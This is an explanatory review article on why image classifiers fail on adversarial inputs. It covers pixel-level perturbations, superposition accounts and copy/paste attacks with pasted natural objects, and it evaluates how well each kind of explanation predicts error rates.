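# Explaining why vision models fail on adversarial inputs: predicting which image changes cause misclassification

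## What it means for an explanation to predict a vision model's errors

A vision model is a computer program that assigns labels or descriptions to images. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from large numbers of example images instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so nobody can tell just by reading the code which images they will get wrong. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, describe a network that correctly classified a photograph of a bee, with 55% confidence. When they pasted a picture of a traffic light into the photograph, the network classified it as a fly, with 97% confidence. They chose the traffic light because they had noticed coloured circles in other images that fooled the same network, and guessed that a real object with coloured circles would work too. Methods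 of this kind start from inputs on which a model has already failed and try to predict which further changes will make it fail.

The network in that case is an image classifier, which gives a whole image one label from a fixed list, along with a confidence score. An object detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and label the box, so it can also miss an object or report one that isn't there. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to fool the model in several boxes of different scales.

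An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered, usually by automated search, so that a model gets it wrong although a person would not. Many papers require the alteration to be tiny, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) requires only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake. The bee with the traffic light qualifies under this broader definition. Its true class, bee, is the source class, and fly, the wrong class that the change is meant to produce, is the target class.

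### Pixels, features and scenes

The changes that researchers study differ a good deal in how easily a person can describe them. A pixel-level perturbation is a small change to pixel values, bounded in size, that usually looks like noise or like nothing at all. The standard recipe, as Gilmer and colleagues give it, is an optimisation problem:

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x + \delta, y)$$

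Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true class, $\delta$ the change to the pixels, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The search looks for the $\delta$ that increases $L$ the most while its size, measured by $\|\cdot\|_p$, is at most $\epsilon$. The resulting change reliably fools the network, but a person can describe almost nothing about it in words.

A feature-level adversary is a visible adversarial pattern that researchers make with an image generator, so that a person can describe it ("coloured circles"). Researchers can then test the description with a copy/paste attack, in which they paste one natural image into another and check whether the model misclassifies the result as predicted.

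Scene parameters are describable properties of the scene, such as distance, time of day, weather or viewpoint. They matter most to people deciding where and when to use a camera system, but they fit badly into the formula above. Moving the camera or waiting for dusk changes nearly every pixel. Gilmer and colleagues point out that even shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which a person would barely notice, is a large perturbation by any of the usual measures for most images.

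### The form of a testable prediction

An operational explanation is a statement of a change $T$, a set of inputs $S$ to which it applies, and an error rate $r$ to expect, which anyone with access to the model can check on new images. "Pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee makes this network err about 70% of the time" has the right form (the 70% is invented for illustration). Writing $f(x)$ for the model's answer, the claim is

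$$P\big(f(T(x)) \neq y \mid x \in S\big) \approx r$$

with $x$ drawn from images that played no part in finding the explanation. Where the explanation names a target class $t$, the condition becomes $f(T(x)) = t$, which is harder to satisfy by accident.

The number means little without two comparisons. The first is with the baseline error rate, $P(f(x) \neq y \mid x \in S)$, which is how often the model errs on comparable inputs without the change. The second is with the error rate under a control change $C$ of the same size that lacks the property named in the explanation, $P(f(C(x)) \neq y \mid x \in S)$. For the traffic light, a reasonable control is a picture of a letterbox of the same size in the same place.

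The control matters because many kinds of arbitrary change cause vision models to make errors. Gilmer and colleagues drew a single line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and tested them on the model that was then the best defended for that dataset. The median number of attempts before the model made an error was six. Someone who had seen only lines at 40 degrees might have built a theory about that angle, which lines at other angles would have refuted.

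Suppose a network misclassifies 8 of 100 new bee photographs when they are unaltered, 20 with a letterbox pasted in, and 70 with a traffic light pasted in. The traffic light itself accounts for about 50 percentage points of the increase, not 62, because pasting in any object adds 12. With only 100 images, the 70% figure also has a sampling error of about nine points either way. The comparison also assumes that $T$ leaves the true class unchanged. If the traffic light is big enough to hide the bee, the error isn't evidence about the model. For scene parameters, it is harder to decide what counts as a control change of "the same size". If the claim is that turning the camera 30 degrees to the left causes errors, a natural control is to turn it 30 degrees to the right.

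Researchers who study explanations in general use a related standard called simulatability, which judges an explanation by how much it helps someone predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output after a change to that input. An operational explanation extends counterfactual simulation from one input to a whole set and attaches a rate.

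### Why an accurate explanation may forecast nothing

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier's answer is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the pixels that contributed most to that answer. Researchers often score such maps for faithfulness, for example by deleting the highlighted pixels and checking that the model's confidence drops. A map can score well on this test and still be useless for predicting errors. If the heat map for the misclassified bee photograph highlights the traffic light, then the traffic light mattered in that photograph. But because the map contains no $T$, $S$ or $r$, it does not show whether a red ball would have had the same effect, or whether the model will misclassify the next bee.

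Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how much people can forecast from heat maps, with 1,150 online participants. Participants studied a few images along with the model's answers, some with heat maps and some without, and then guessed the model's answers on new images with no map in view. The score for a heat-map method is a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

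The score is the accuracy of people who trained on $K$ images with explanations divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped. On a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, the best method scored 1.34. The third task bears on failures because it used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. The six methods scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on this task, and none gave a significant benefit. Faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would be useful. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps didn't help because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network but not which features it detected there, and the two species of fox differ in the shape of the same part, the ears.

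Heat maps are also poorly suited to showing the effects of lighting and contrast, which are properties of the whole image rather than of particular pixels. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem after a study in which 64 people predicted whether a network would recognise cats and horses. Heat maps raised their accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7%. On images the network got wrong, participants predicted correctly less than half the time, apparently because they overestimated how often it would succeed. However, the study's design doesn't support firm conclusions about errors alone.

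The evidence on heat maps is mixed. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) found that they helped people predict a classifier's answers on adversarial images, but helped significantly less on its ordinary errors. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people judged whether a model that answers questions about pictures would be right. Attention maps, which are similar to heat maps, barely changed their accuracy (56.87% with maps, 57.18% without). *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, reports that the benefit depends on the task and the cause of the error. Maps gave people a more realistic view of models that relied on spurious correlations, but not of models trained with labelling errors. Heat maps are therefore a decent source of hypotheses about $T$, but those hypotheses still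 need testing.

Accounts of a network's internal circuits, meaning descriptions of how particular units combine to produce an answer, have to pass the same test. Colin and colleagues mention the extreme case of a full list of the network's parameters, which is a perfectly faithful explanation but one from which no human could predict anything. Less extreme accounts can also miss the error that matters. Casper and colleagues generated pictures that drive the network's "fly" output as high as possible and found only limited evidence of anything like a traffic light in them. They suggest that such pictures show what is typical of flies, whereas the failure depends on what changes the network's answer from "bee" to "fly". Other researchers have successfully designed copy/paste attacks by studying internal units, so internal accounts can lead to operational explanations.

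### Failure rules, precision and recall

Often an engineer takes unaltered images and the model's answers and looks for a failure rule, which is a condition on scene parameters or image attributes under which errors are more frequent, such as "at night and more than 40 metres away". In the notation above, $T$ leaves the image unchanged and $S$ is the set of inputs that match the rule. A failure rule's precision is the share of matching inputs that the model gets wrong. Its recall is the share of all the model's errors that match the rule.

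Take 1,000 images, on 100 of which the model errs, and a rule that matches 50 images.

| | Model errs | Model is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matches | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rule does not match | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rule's precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its recall is 40/100, or 40%. The baseline error rate over all the images is 10%, so an image that matches the rule is eight times as likely to fail as an average one. The model also fails on 60 of the 950 images that don't match, about 6.3%, and these make up most of its errors. A user who hears only the precision might wrongly conclude that the model is safe whenever the rule doesn't apply.

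It is easy to raise either figure by letting the other fall. A rule that matches every image has 100% recall and 10% precision, and a rule that picks out one known failure has 100% precision and 1% recall. We learn nothing new from either rule. A failure rule also describes only a correlation. Night images may fail because they are dark, or because they came from a different camera. To separate these causes, someone has to photograph or simulate the same scene in both lighting conditions, which again requires a real $T$ and a control.

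A subtler inflation comes from measuring precision on the images that suggested the rule. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, study methods that search for blindspots, which they define as sets of images that share a human-understandable concept and on which the model does significantly worse than on the rest. They imagine a classifier with 90% accuracy on "zebras with people". A method that favours high-error groups could return just the 10% of those images that the classifier got wrong. A person would look at the group, correctly describe it as zebras with people, and believe that the classifier always fails on such images. The remedy is to write down the description first, then collect fresh images that fit it and count the errors. (Plumb and colleagues also use the word "precision", but for the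 share of a proposed group that falls inside a known blindspot, so their figures are not comparable with the 80% above.)

### Finding failures and counting them

Adversarial search has the zebra problem in an acute form, because it throws away everything that doesn't fail. Engineers who validate safety-critical systems keep the relevant questions apart. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines three tasks, which carry over to images as follows, with $p(x)$ for how likely an image is to turn up in use:

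- Falsification: find any $x$ such that $f(x) \neq y$.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the $x$ with the highest $p(x)$ among those where $f(x) \neq y$.
- Failure probability estimation: compute $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\big]$, the average rate of failure over the inputs that turn up.

Falsification does not use $p(x)$, so a thousand successful attacks are compatible with almost any failure rate in use. They also may not represent a thousand different problems. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. The examples chosen for presentation can be even more selective. Casper and colleagues illustrate each of their pasted objects with the six photographs,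 out of 50, on which it raised the target-class confidence most. This is a fair way to show that a failure exists, but readers can infer little from it about the results on the other 44.

Errors can exist but be extremely rare. Gilmer and colleagues cite a result on a synthetic, high-dimensional dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose error rate on random test inputs was below $10^{-8}$. They add that nobody had shown a similarly tight relation between test error and nearby errors for image datasets.

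To predict how often a model will make errors, we need to know how often the condition in an operational explanation occurs, as well as the error rate when it does. If traffic lights overlap bees in one photograph in a million, a 70% error rate on those photographs adds less than one error per million. In the 1,000-image example, the rule matched 5% of the images. Suppose a delivery company works mostly after dark, so that 30% of its images match, and the error rates inside and outside the rule stay the same. Its overall error rate is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 6.3%, or about 28%, compared with 10% on the original test set.

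All this assumes that inputs arrive by chance. Gilmer and colleagues regard test error as the best estimate of how often a model will err on the kind of data the test set came from, but one of them, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees in the same paper with giving so much weight to the volume of errors. For security, he argues, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. An attacker doesn't sample at random, and can sometimes produce at will a failure that random sampling would essentially never hit. How much weight each view deserves depends on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a model trained to resist small perturbations had somewhat lower ordinary accuracy, and was a better choice than an undefended model only if attackers would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

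## Explaining small pixel perturbations

Pixel-level perturbations are the hardest image changes to explain operationally, because people who look at them see nothing they can name. This is largely because of how attackers compute them.

### How the search produces a perturbation

Consider a toy classifier that looks at four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and answers "bee" if the total is positive and "fly" if it is negative. With weights $w = (0.5, -0.3, 0.2, -0.4)$ and an image $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5)$, the total is 0.08, so the answer is "bee". An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.1 should darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten the pixels with negative ones:

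$$w \cdot (x + \delta) = 0.08 - 0.1\,(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = -0.06$$

The answer is now "fly". No pixel moved by more than 0.1, but all four moved in the direction that hurts.

The effect grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the total moves by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.015. A network can therefore classify an image correctly despite ordinary camera noise and still misclassify it after a perturbation that looks just like that noise.

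In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021), Elliott, Law and Russell recounted this argument and a second one about network depth. A deep network passes the image through many layers of multiplication, and a small change in some directions can grow exponentially from layer to layer.

A deep network has no single list of weights, but its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each pixel, plays the same role for small changes around a given image. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps:

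$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(i)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to at most $\epsilon$. The procedure doesn't favour smooth shapes or recognisable objects, so neighbouring pixels often change in opposite directions and the perturbation looks like static.

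### Attempts at a description, 2018 to 2021

Several groups tried to explain in human terms what a small pixel perturbation does. Their work is now mostly of historical interest because it dealt with image classifiers of that period, but each attempt shows a different way an explanation can be inadequate for predicting which image changes cause misclassification.

*Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019) explains a perturbation by comparing the attributes predicted for an image and its perturbed copy. A second, simpler model converts the network's internal features into scores for attributes such as "blue head", then chooses the class whose attribute list, written by human annotators, is nearest to those scores. The explanation lists the attributes that changed most, and an object detector draws a box around each one it can find in the picture.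 When a perturbed painted bunting was misclassified as a herring gull, the predicted attributes changed from "red belly" and "blue head" to "white belly" and "white head". The detector drew no box for "white head" because the bird in the picture didn't have one.

For most of the perturbed images, the predicted attributes were closer to the wrong class than to the true one. Because the attribute model picks the nearest class, this finding is close to a restatement of the error. Predicting the error would require identifying, from the unaltered photograph, which wrong class the model will choose after the attack. This might be possible for birds, since untargeted attacks (those that accept any wrong answer) tended to push a bird image into the most similar species. On two datasets with broader categories, images did not necessarily move to the most similar class, and Gulshad and colleagues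 did not test the pattern as a prediction.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019), compared how far accuracy fell. At the smallest perturbation size, the ordinary classifier dropped from 81% to 31% on bird species but only from 93.5% to 70.5% on general animal classes. The attribute-based classifier lost about 20 points on both. One reason the paper proposes is that similar species share many attributes, so an attack has to change many of them at once. This could become a rule for predicting which sets of classes are vulnerable, but three datasets are too few to establish one.

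Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, asked instead what each part of a perturbation contributes. They divided the image into a grid, removed the perturbation from one region at a time, and recorded how far the score of the true class recovered ($d_0$) and how far the score of the target class fell ($d_t$). The ratio of the two sorts the regions:

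$$r = \log_2\frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

When $r$ is above 1, the region mainly promotes the target class, and when it is below −1, the region mainly suppresses the true class. If removing one region's perturbation lowers the "bullfrog" score by 4 points and raises the "Japanese spaniel" score by 1, then $r = 2$ and the region mainly promotes "bullfrog". (These scores are invented, but the pair of classes is from the paper.) The suppressing regions tended to coincide with the parts of the image the network used to recognise the true class, and the promoting regions with the parts it used for the target class. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual units inside the network. When the prediction changed from table lamp to sofa bed, activity fell in units that respond to lamps and rose in units that respond to sofas.

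If an attack has to promote the target class as well as suppress the true class, then confining it to the region that matters for the true class should require much more distortion. The researchers tested this on an image of a flatworm that an attack had made the model classify as a knot. The confined attack still worked, but its largest regional distortion rose from 0.25 to 1.2. The explanation correctly predicted the effect of confining the attack, although the researchers already knew that the model failed on this image.

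Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, traced the error through the layers. Their tool, AEVis, first looks for the smallest set of neurons $N_s$ that preserves the network's prediction $p(x)$:

$$\underset{N_s \subseteq N}{\arg\min}\; \big(p(x) - p(x; N_s)\big)^2 + \lambda |N_s|^2$$

The first term penalises any change in the prediction when only those neurons are used, and the second penalises large sets. The tool then compares these neurons' activity on normal and perturbed images, layer by layer. An expert gave it eleven photographs of pandas and eleven perturbed copies that a 101-layer network misclassified as guenon monkeys. Activity was almost identical in the early layers, then diverged sharply at one layer. In that layer, a group of neurons that normally responds to a dark patch like a panda's ear had stopped responding, and in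 the next layer the neurons for a panda's face also failed to respond. The expert traced the "monkey" answer to a dark strip between two bright strips in one corner of the picture, which had activated the neurons for a guenon's face.

An obvious test of this explanation is to paste a dark strip between two bright ones into other panda photographs, but the paper doesn't report one. It does show that the explanation carries over poorly to another network. VGG-16 classified the same perturbed panda as a beagle, apparently because the panda's black ear resembled a beagle's nose. The expert also remarked that different adversarial examples may have different subtle causes. Two case studies are too few to establish how often a missing ear causes the error.

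Elliott and colleagues changed the attack itself. To the usual objective they added a perceptual penalty, which charges the attacker for disturbing the activity of the network's intermediate layers:

$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \big\|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the margin by which the original class leads, $T$ is a target below zero, and $C^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$. The penalty blocks changes that rely on growing from layer to layer. The resulting perturbation is still invisible to the eye, but it falls mostly on the object rather than the background. Blurring and enlarging it produces a heat map. In a test of whether the map's strongest point lies on the right object, the penalty raised the success rate from 83.4% to at best 85.1%. The map has the same weakness as other heat maps, and it does not predict new failures.

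### A signal that people cannot see

The attempts above assume that a perturbation's effect can be described in words like "ear" or "white belly". The best-known evidence against this is an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They slightly perturbed a photograph of, say, a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then added it to a new dataset with the label "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing the wrong class at random each time. To a person, nearly every label in the new dataset looks wrong. They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

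The network was right 63% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, every image received the label of the next class on the list. A network that learned from the visible content would then mislabel nearly everything and score close to zero, but the actual network scored 44%, which it could have done only by learning from the perturbations.

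Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. On this view, the network that answers "cat" is responding to real evidence of a cat, but people don't perceive that evidence. A faithful explanation of the error might therefore exist but be impossible to put into human words, and "white belly" would be only the closest available description. The experiment shows that such patterns exist and are strong enough to learn from, but not that every perturbation works this way.

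At least some of what sways networks also sways human vision at a first glance, which blurs the boundary between human and machine perception. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled a group of networks at once, then showed the images to people for less than a tenth of a second. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and the perturbations shifted their choices towards the target class. Turning the perturbations upside down weakened the effect, so they probably did more than obscure the picture. However, the perturbations were large enough to notice on a screen, and the experiment recorded only people's choices, not their descriptions of what they saw.

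### Superposition accounts, 2025 and 2026

More recent work asks why networks should be so easy to push around in the first place. One candidate is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, such as a direction for "striped" or "has wheels". In a space of $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can be at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more than $d$ features has to let some of them overlap. When it reads off the strength of feature $j$, it gets a mixture:

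$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the true strength of feature $j$, and the sum is interference from every other feature that overlaps with it. Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so the interference stays small and the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker can activate many at once. Suppose that 400 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Raising each by 0.025 adds 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the "cat" reading, as much as a real cat might, although no single feature has changed much. (These numbers are invented.)

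Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. It would explain why perturbations look like noise, since the 400 features share only their overlap with the target. It would also change how we interpret the relabelling experiment, because the perturbations would consist of fragments of features that are useful for recognising cats.

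Gorton and Lewis's evidence comes mostly from small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then try to reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition in these networks, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training, or training on perturbed inputs with the correct answers, reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, ResNet18, so they relied on indirect signs. Sparse autoencoders, tools for separating overlapping features, reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't determine from this evidence how much of the vulnerability in real models is due to superposition.

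Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account to the older one. He trained the same kind of toy network on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, representing robust and non-robust features respectively. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at each of the four settings he tried. This result seems largely built into the design. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, while the attack budget, calculated from the paper's settings, was about 1 or more, so any network under attack would likely benefit from dropping the weak features. Elimadi describes these features as an approximation and names real models as the next step.

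For predicting failures, the most useful paper in this group is Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, because it derives the perturbation before running the attack. In its artificial task, each input number counts as evidence for exactly one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to squeeze this evidence through fewer dimensions than there are classes. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, the most effective small perturbation is then

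$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match, and random directions scored 0).

A match of this kind is not yet evidence for superposition, since the formula holds for a linear network whether or not its features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise cautions that an attack formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Stronger evidence comes from a control in which Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes. The network learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial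 example. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the right answer. The task contained no misleading patterns for a network to pick up, so superposition was enough to create the vulnerability without them. This account differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues because it attributes a feature's brittleness to how a particular network stores it. The same feature could be robust in a network that stored it without overlap.

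The account also predicts that networks with the same arrangement of overlaps should share weaknesses, so a perturbation made for one should transfer to another, fooling it too. The arrangement depends on which features tend to occur together in the training data. When these correlations were strong enough to force nearly identical arrangements, 98% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks. With weaker correlations, 33% transferred, and with no correlations, 5% did.

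Stevinson and colleagues then turned to image classifiers, where they used only the weights of the last layer to predict which other classes an attack would disturb. When an attack turns a truck into a car, for instance, it also lowers the score for "horse" and raises the score for "ship". They correlated the predicted disturbances with the actual ones, leaving out the source and target classes, which would have inflated the result. On CIFAR-10, the correlation depended heavily on how tightly they had squeezed the network:

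| Dimensions before the last layer | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correlation between prediction and attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The forecast is most accurate for the network that performs its task least well. Part of the 0.89 correlation may also come from having only two dimensions, which limits the directions an attack can take. In networks without an artificial limit on dimensions, the correlation rose from 0.14 at the lightest setting of weight decay (a standard training penalty on large weights) to 0.79 at the heaviest, as the network came to use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and they expect other causes to matter more in some models.

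Even when this kind of forecast succeeds, it predicts only class scores. It doesn't show what share of new photographs the model will misclassify, or identify a property that a person could look for in a photograph. Researchers who wanted such a property gave up on tiny changes and searched for feature-level adversaries.

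## Describable adversarial features and tests with pasted objects

A search for a feature-level adversary is much like a search for a pixel-level perturbation, but it adjusts an image generator instead of individual pixels. Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand labelled classes. Changing the activity inside the generator alters the shapes, colours and textures in its pictures, so the result usually resembles something a person can name.

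### Searching inside an image generator

In the simplest version, the generator draws a square patch that covers one sixteenth of a photograph. A second version redraws part of a picture that the generator itself made, and a third cuts out the redrawn part, whatever its shape, so that researchers can paste it elsewhere. Square patches generally worked best. All three versions solve the same problem:

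$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[L_{CE}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{targ}\big) + L_{reg}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the generator's activity, $x$ is a source photograph, $t$ is a random transformation such as blurring or rotation, and $l$ is a random position. $A$ assembles the altered image, and $C$ is the classifier under attack. The first loss is small when the classifier confidently predicts the target class, and the second penalises patches with an unwanted appearance.

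Averaging over $x$, $t$ and $l$ makes the result useful for explanation. A patch trained on many bees, at many positions and angles, has to exploit something that bee photographs have in common, whereas a patch that works on one photograph may exploit a coincidence in it. This common feature gives the set $S$ required for an operational explanation.

The full version of the second loss has four terms:

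$$L_{reg}(a) = \lambda_1 TV(a) + \lambda_2 L_{logistic}\big(D(P(a))\big) + \lambda_3 H\big(C'(P(a))\big) - \lambda_4 L_{CE}\big(C'(P(a)),\, y_{targ}\big)$$

$P(a)$ is the patch on its own, enlarged to the size of a full image. The first term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels to discourage static. The other three disguise the patch. $D$ is a network trained to distinguish generated pictures from photographs, and its term favours patches that look real. $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier's output, which is low when that classifier gives one class most of the probability, so this term favours patches that look like a specific object. The last term has a minus sign, so it favours patches that the second classifier does not classify as the target class. The search produces the disguise without the researchers choosing it. For example, one patch designed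 to make the network output "pufferfish" looks like a crane.

Casper and colleagues tested seven variants of their method. For each, they generated patches until they had 250 that the network did not itself classify as the target class. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the network's confidence in the target class. The least effective variant optimised pixels directly, without a generator or disguise terms. Pasting in real pictures of the target class produced an average confidence of only 0.24%. A small picture of the target is therefore a weak attack on a random photograph, and the optimised patches worked by some stronger means. Some of the optimised patches also fooled the network after being printed and photographed.

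### From a motif to a pasted object

To turn a patch into an explanation, a person chooses a source class and a target class, generates several adversaries and looks for a motif that resembles a natural object. The person then pastes photographs of that object into photographs of the source class. Casper and colleagues left out the disguise terms at this stage and kept only the penalty on static. They found the example of the bee with the traffic light this way.

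The photograph in which the network mistook that bee for a fly, with 97% confidence, was selected in two steps. The researchers used up to 10 natural patches for the attack, then showed only the best 6 of 50 photographs. An impressive example chosen from up to 500 combinations of patch and photograph doesn't imply a high error rate. The paper gives average confidences before and after pasting only for those six photographs, so this explanation has a change $T$ and a set $S$ but no error rate $r$.

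The researchers tested four pairs of classes in all. In another success, a blue object made the network mistake Indian elephants for African ones. The follow-up paper, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), reports that the attempt to make the network mistake traffic lights for flies failed. The original paper describes its evaluation as a proof of concept.

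The pasting test goes back to Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They fed a million photographs through InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded one layer's activity at a random spot in each. They placed similar records close together on a map, then generated a picture for each cell of the map showing what kind of input would produce its average activity. They also estimated which classes each cell supported. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", the picture for one cell that favoured the shark resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The network apparently used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

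Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the model's classification to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball", so the prediction holds only for some sizes. A similar comparison suggested that noodles would turn a frying pan into a wok, but pasted noodles had a weaker effect. Carter and colleagues noted afterwards that the noodle pictures had been less strongly associated with "wok" to begin with.

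Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each of their examples on 1,000 photographs of the source class. The patches changed the answer to the target class on about 2 in 5 photographs, or about 1 in 2 when they also chose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it wasn't just covering up the evidence for the original class. The older paper comes closer to an operational explanation than the bee example does, because it reports a rate over many photographs and includes a control. However, the photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the test didn't measure the success rate on new images. Carter and colleagues also tested only one network, and they note that many class comparisons don't suggest a patch of this kind.

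### SNAFUE, the automated version

Both methods rely on a person to notice a motif and think of a matching object. SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) does this part automatically. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell ran it on ResNet18, another ImageNet classifier. For each pair of source and target classes, it works as follows:

1. It trains 30 synthetic feature-level patches and keeps the 10 that fool the network best.
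2. It passes these patches, along with a pool of 265,457 natural images, through the network and records the activity of the last layer before the final classification. (The paper gives this total, but the image sources it lists add up to 245,457.)
3. It measures the cosine similarity between each natural image's activity and each synthetic patch's activity, giving more weight to the synthetic patches that work best and to the features they share.
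4. It shortlists the 300 natural images most similar to any synthetic patch, leaving out those for which the network ranks the target class among its top ten guesses.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the 10 that raise the target-class confidence most.

A person then looks at the ten images and names what they share. Pasted cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pasted children made it classify two-seater bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs. They attribute other errors, such as associating black-and-white birds with killer whales, to quirks in how this network represents images. SNAFUE also found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of from earlier papers.

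For a broader search, they paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. They also paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related objects. They chose clothing because it tends to appear with people, and a driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for something else is dangerous. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of photographs classified as the target class with the patch, minus the share without it.

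| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

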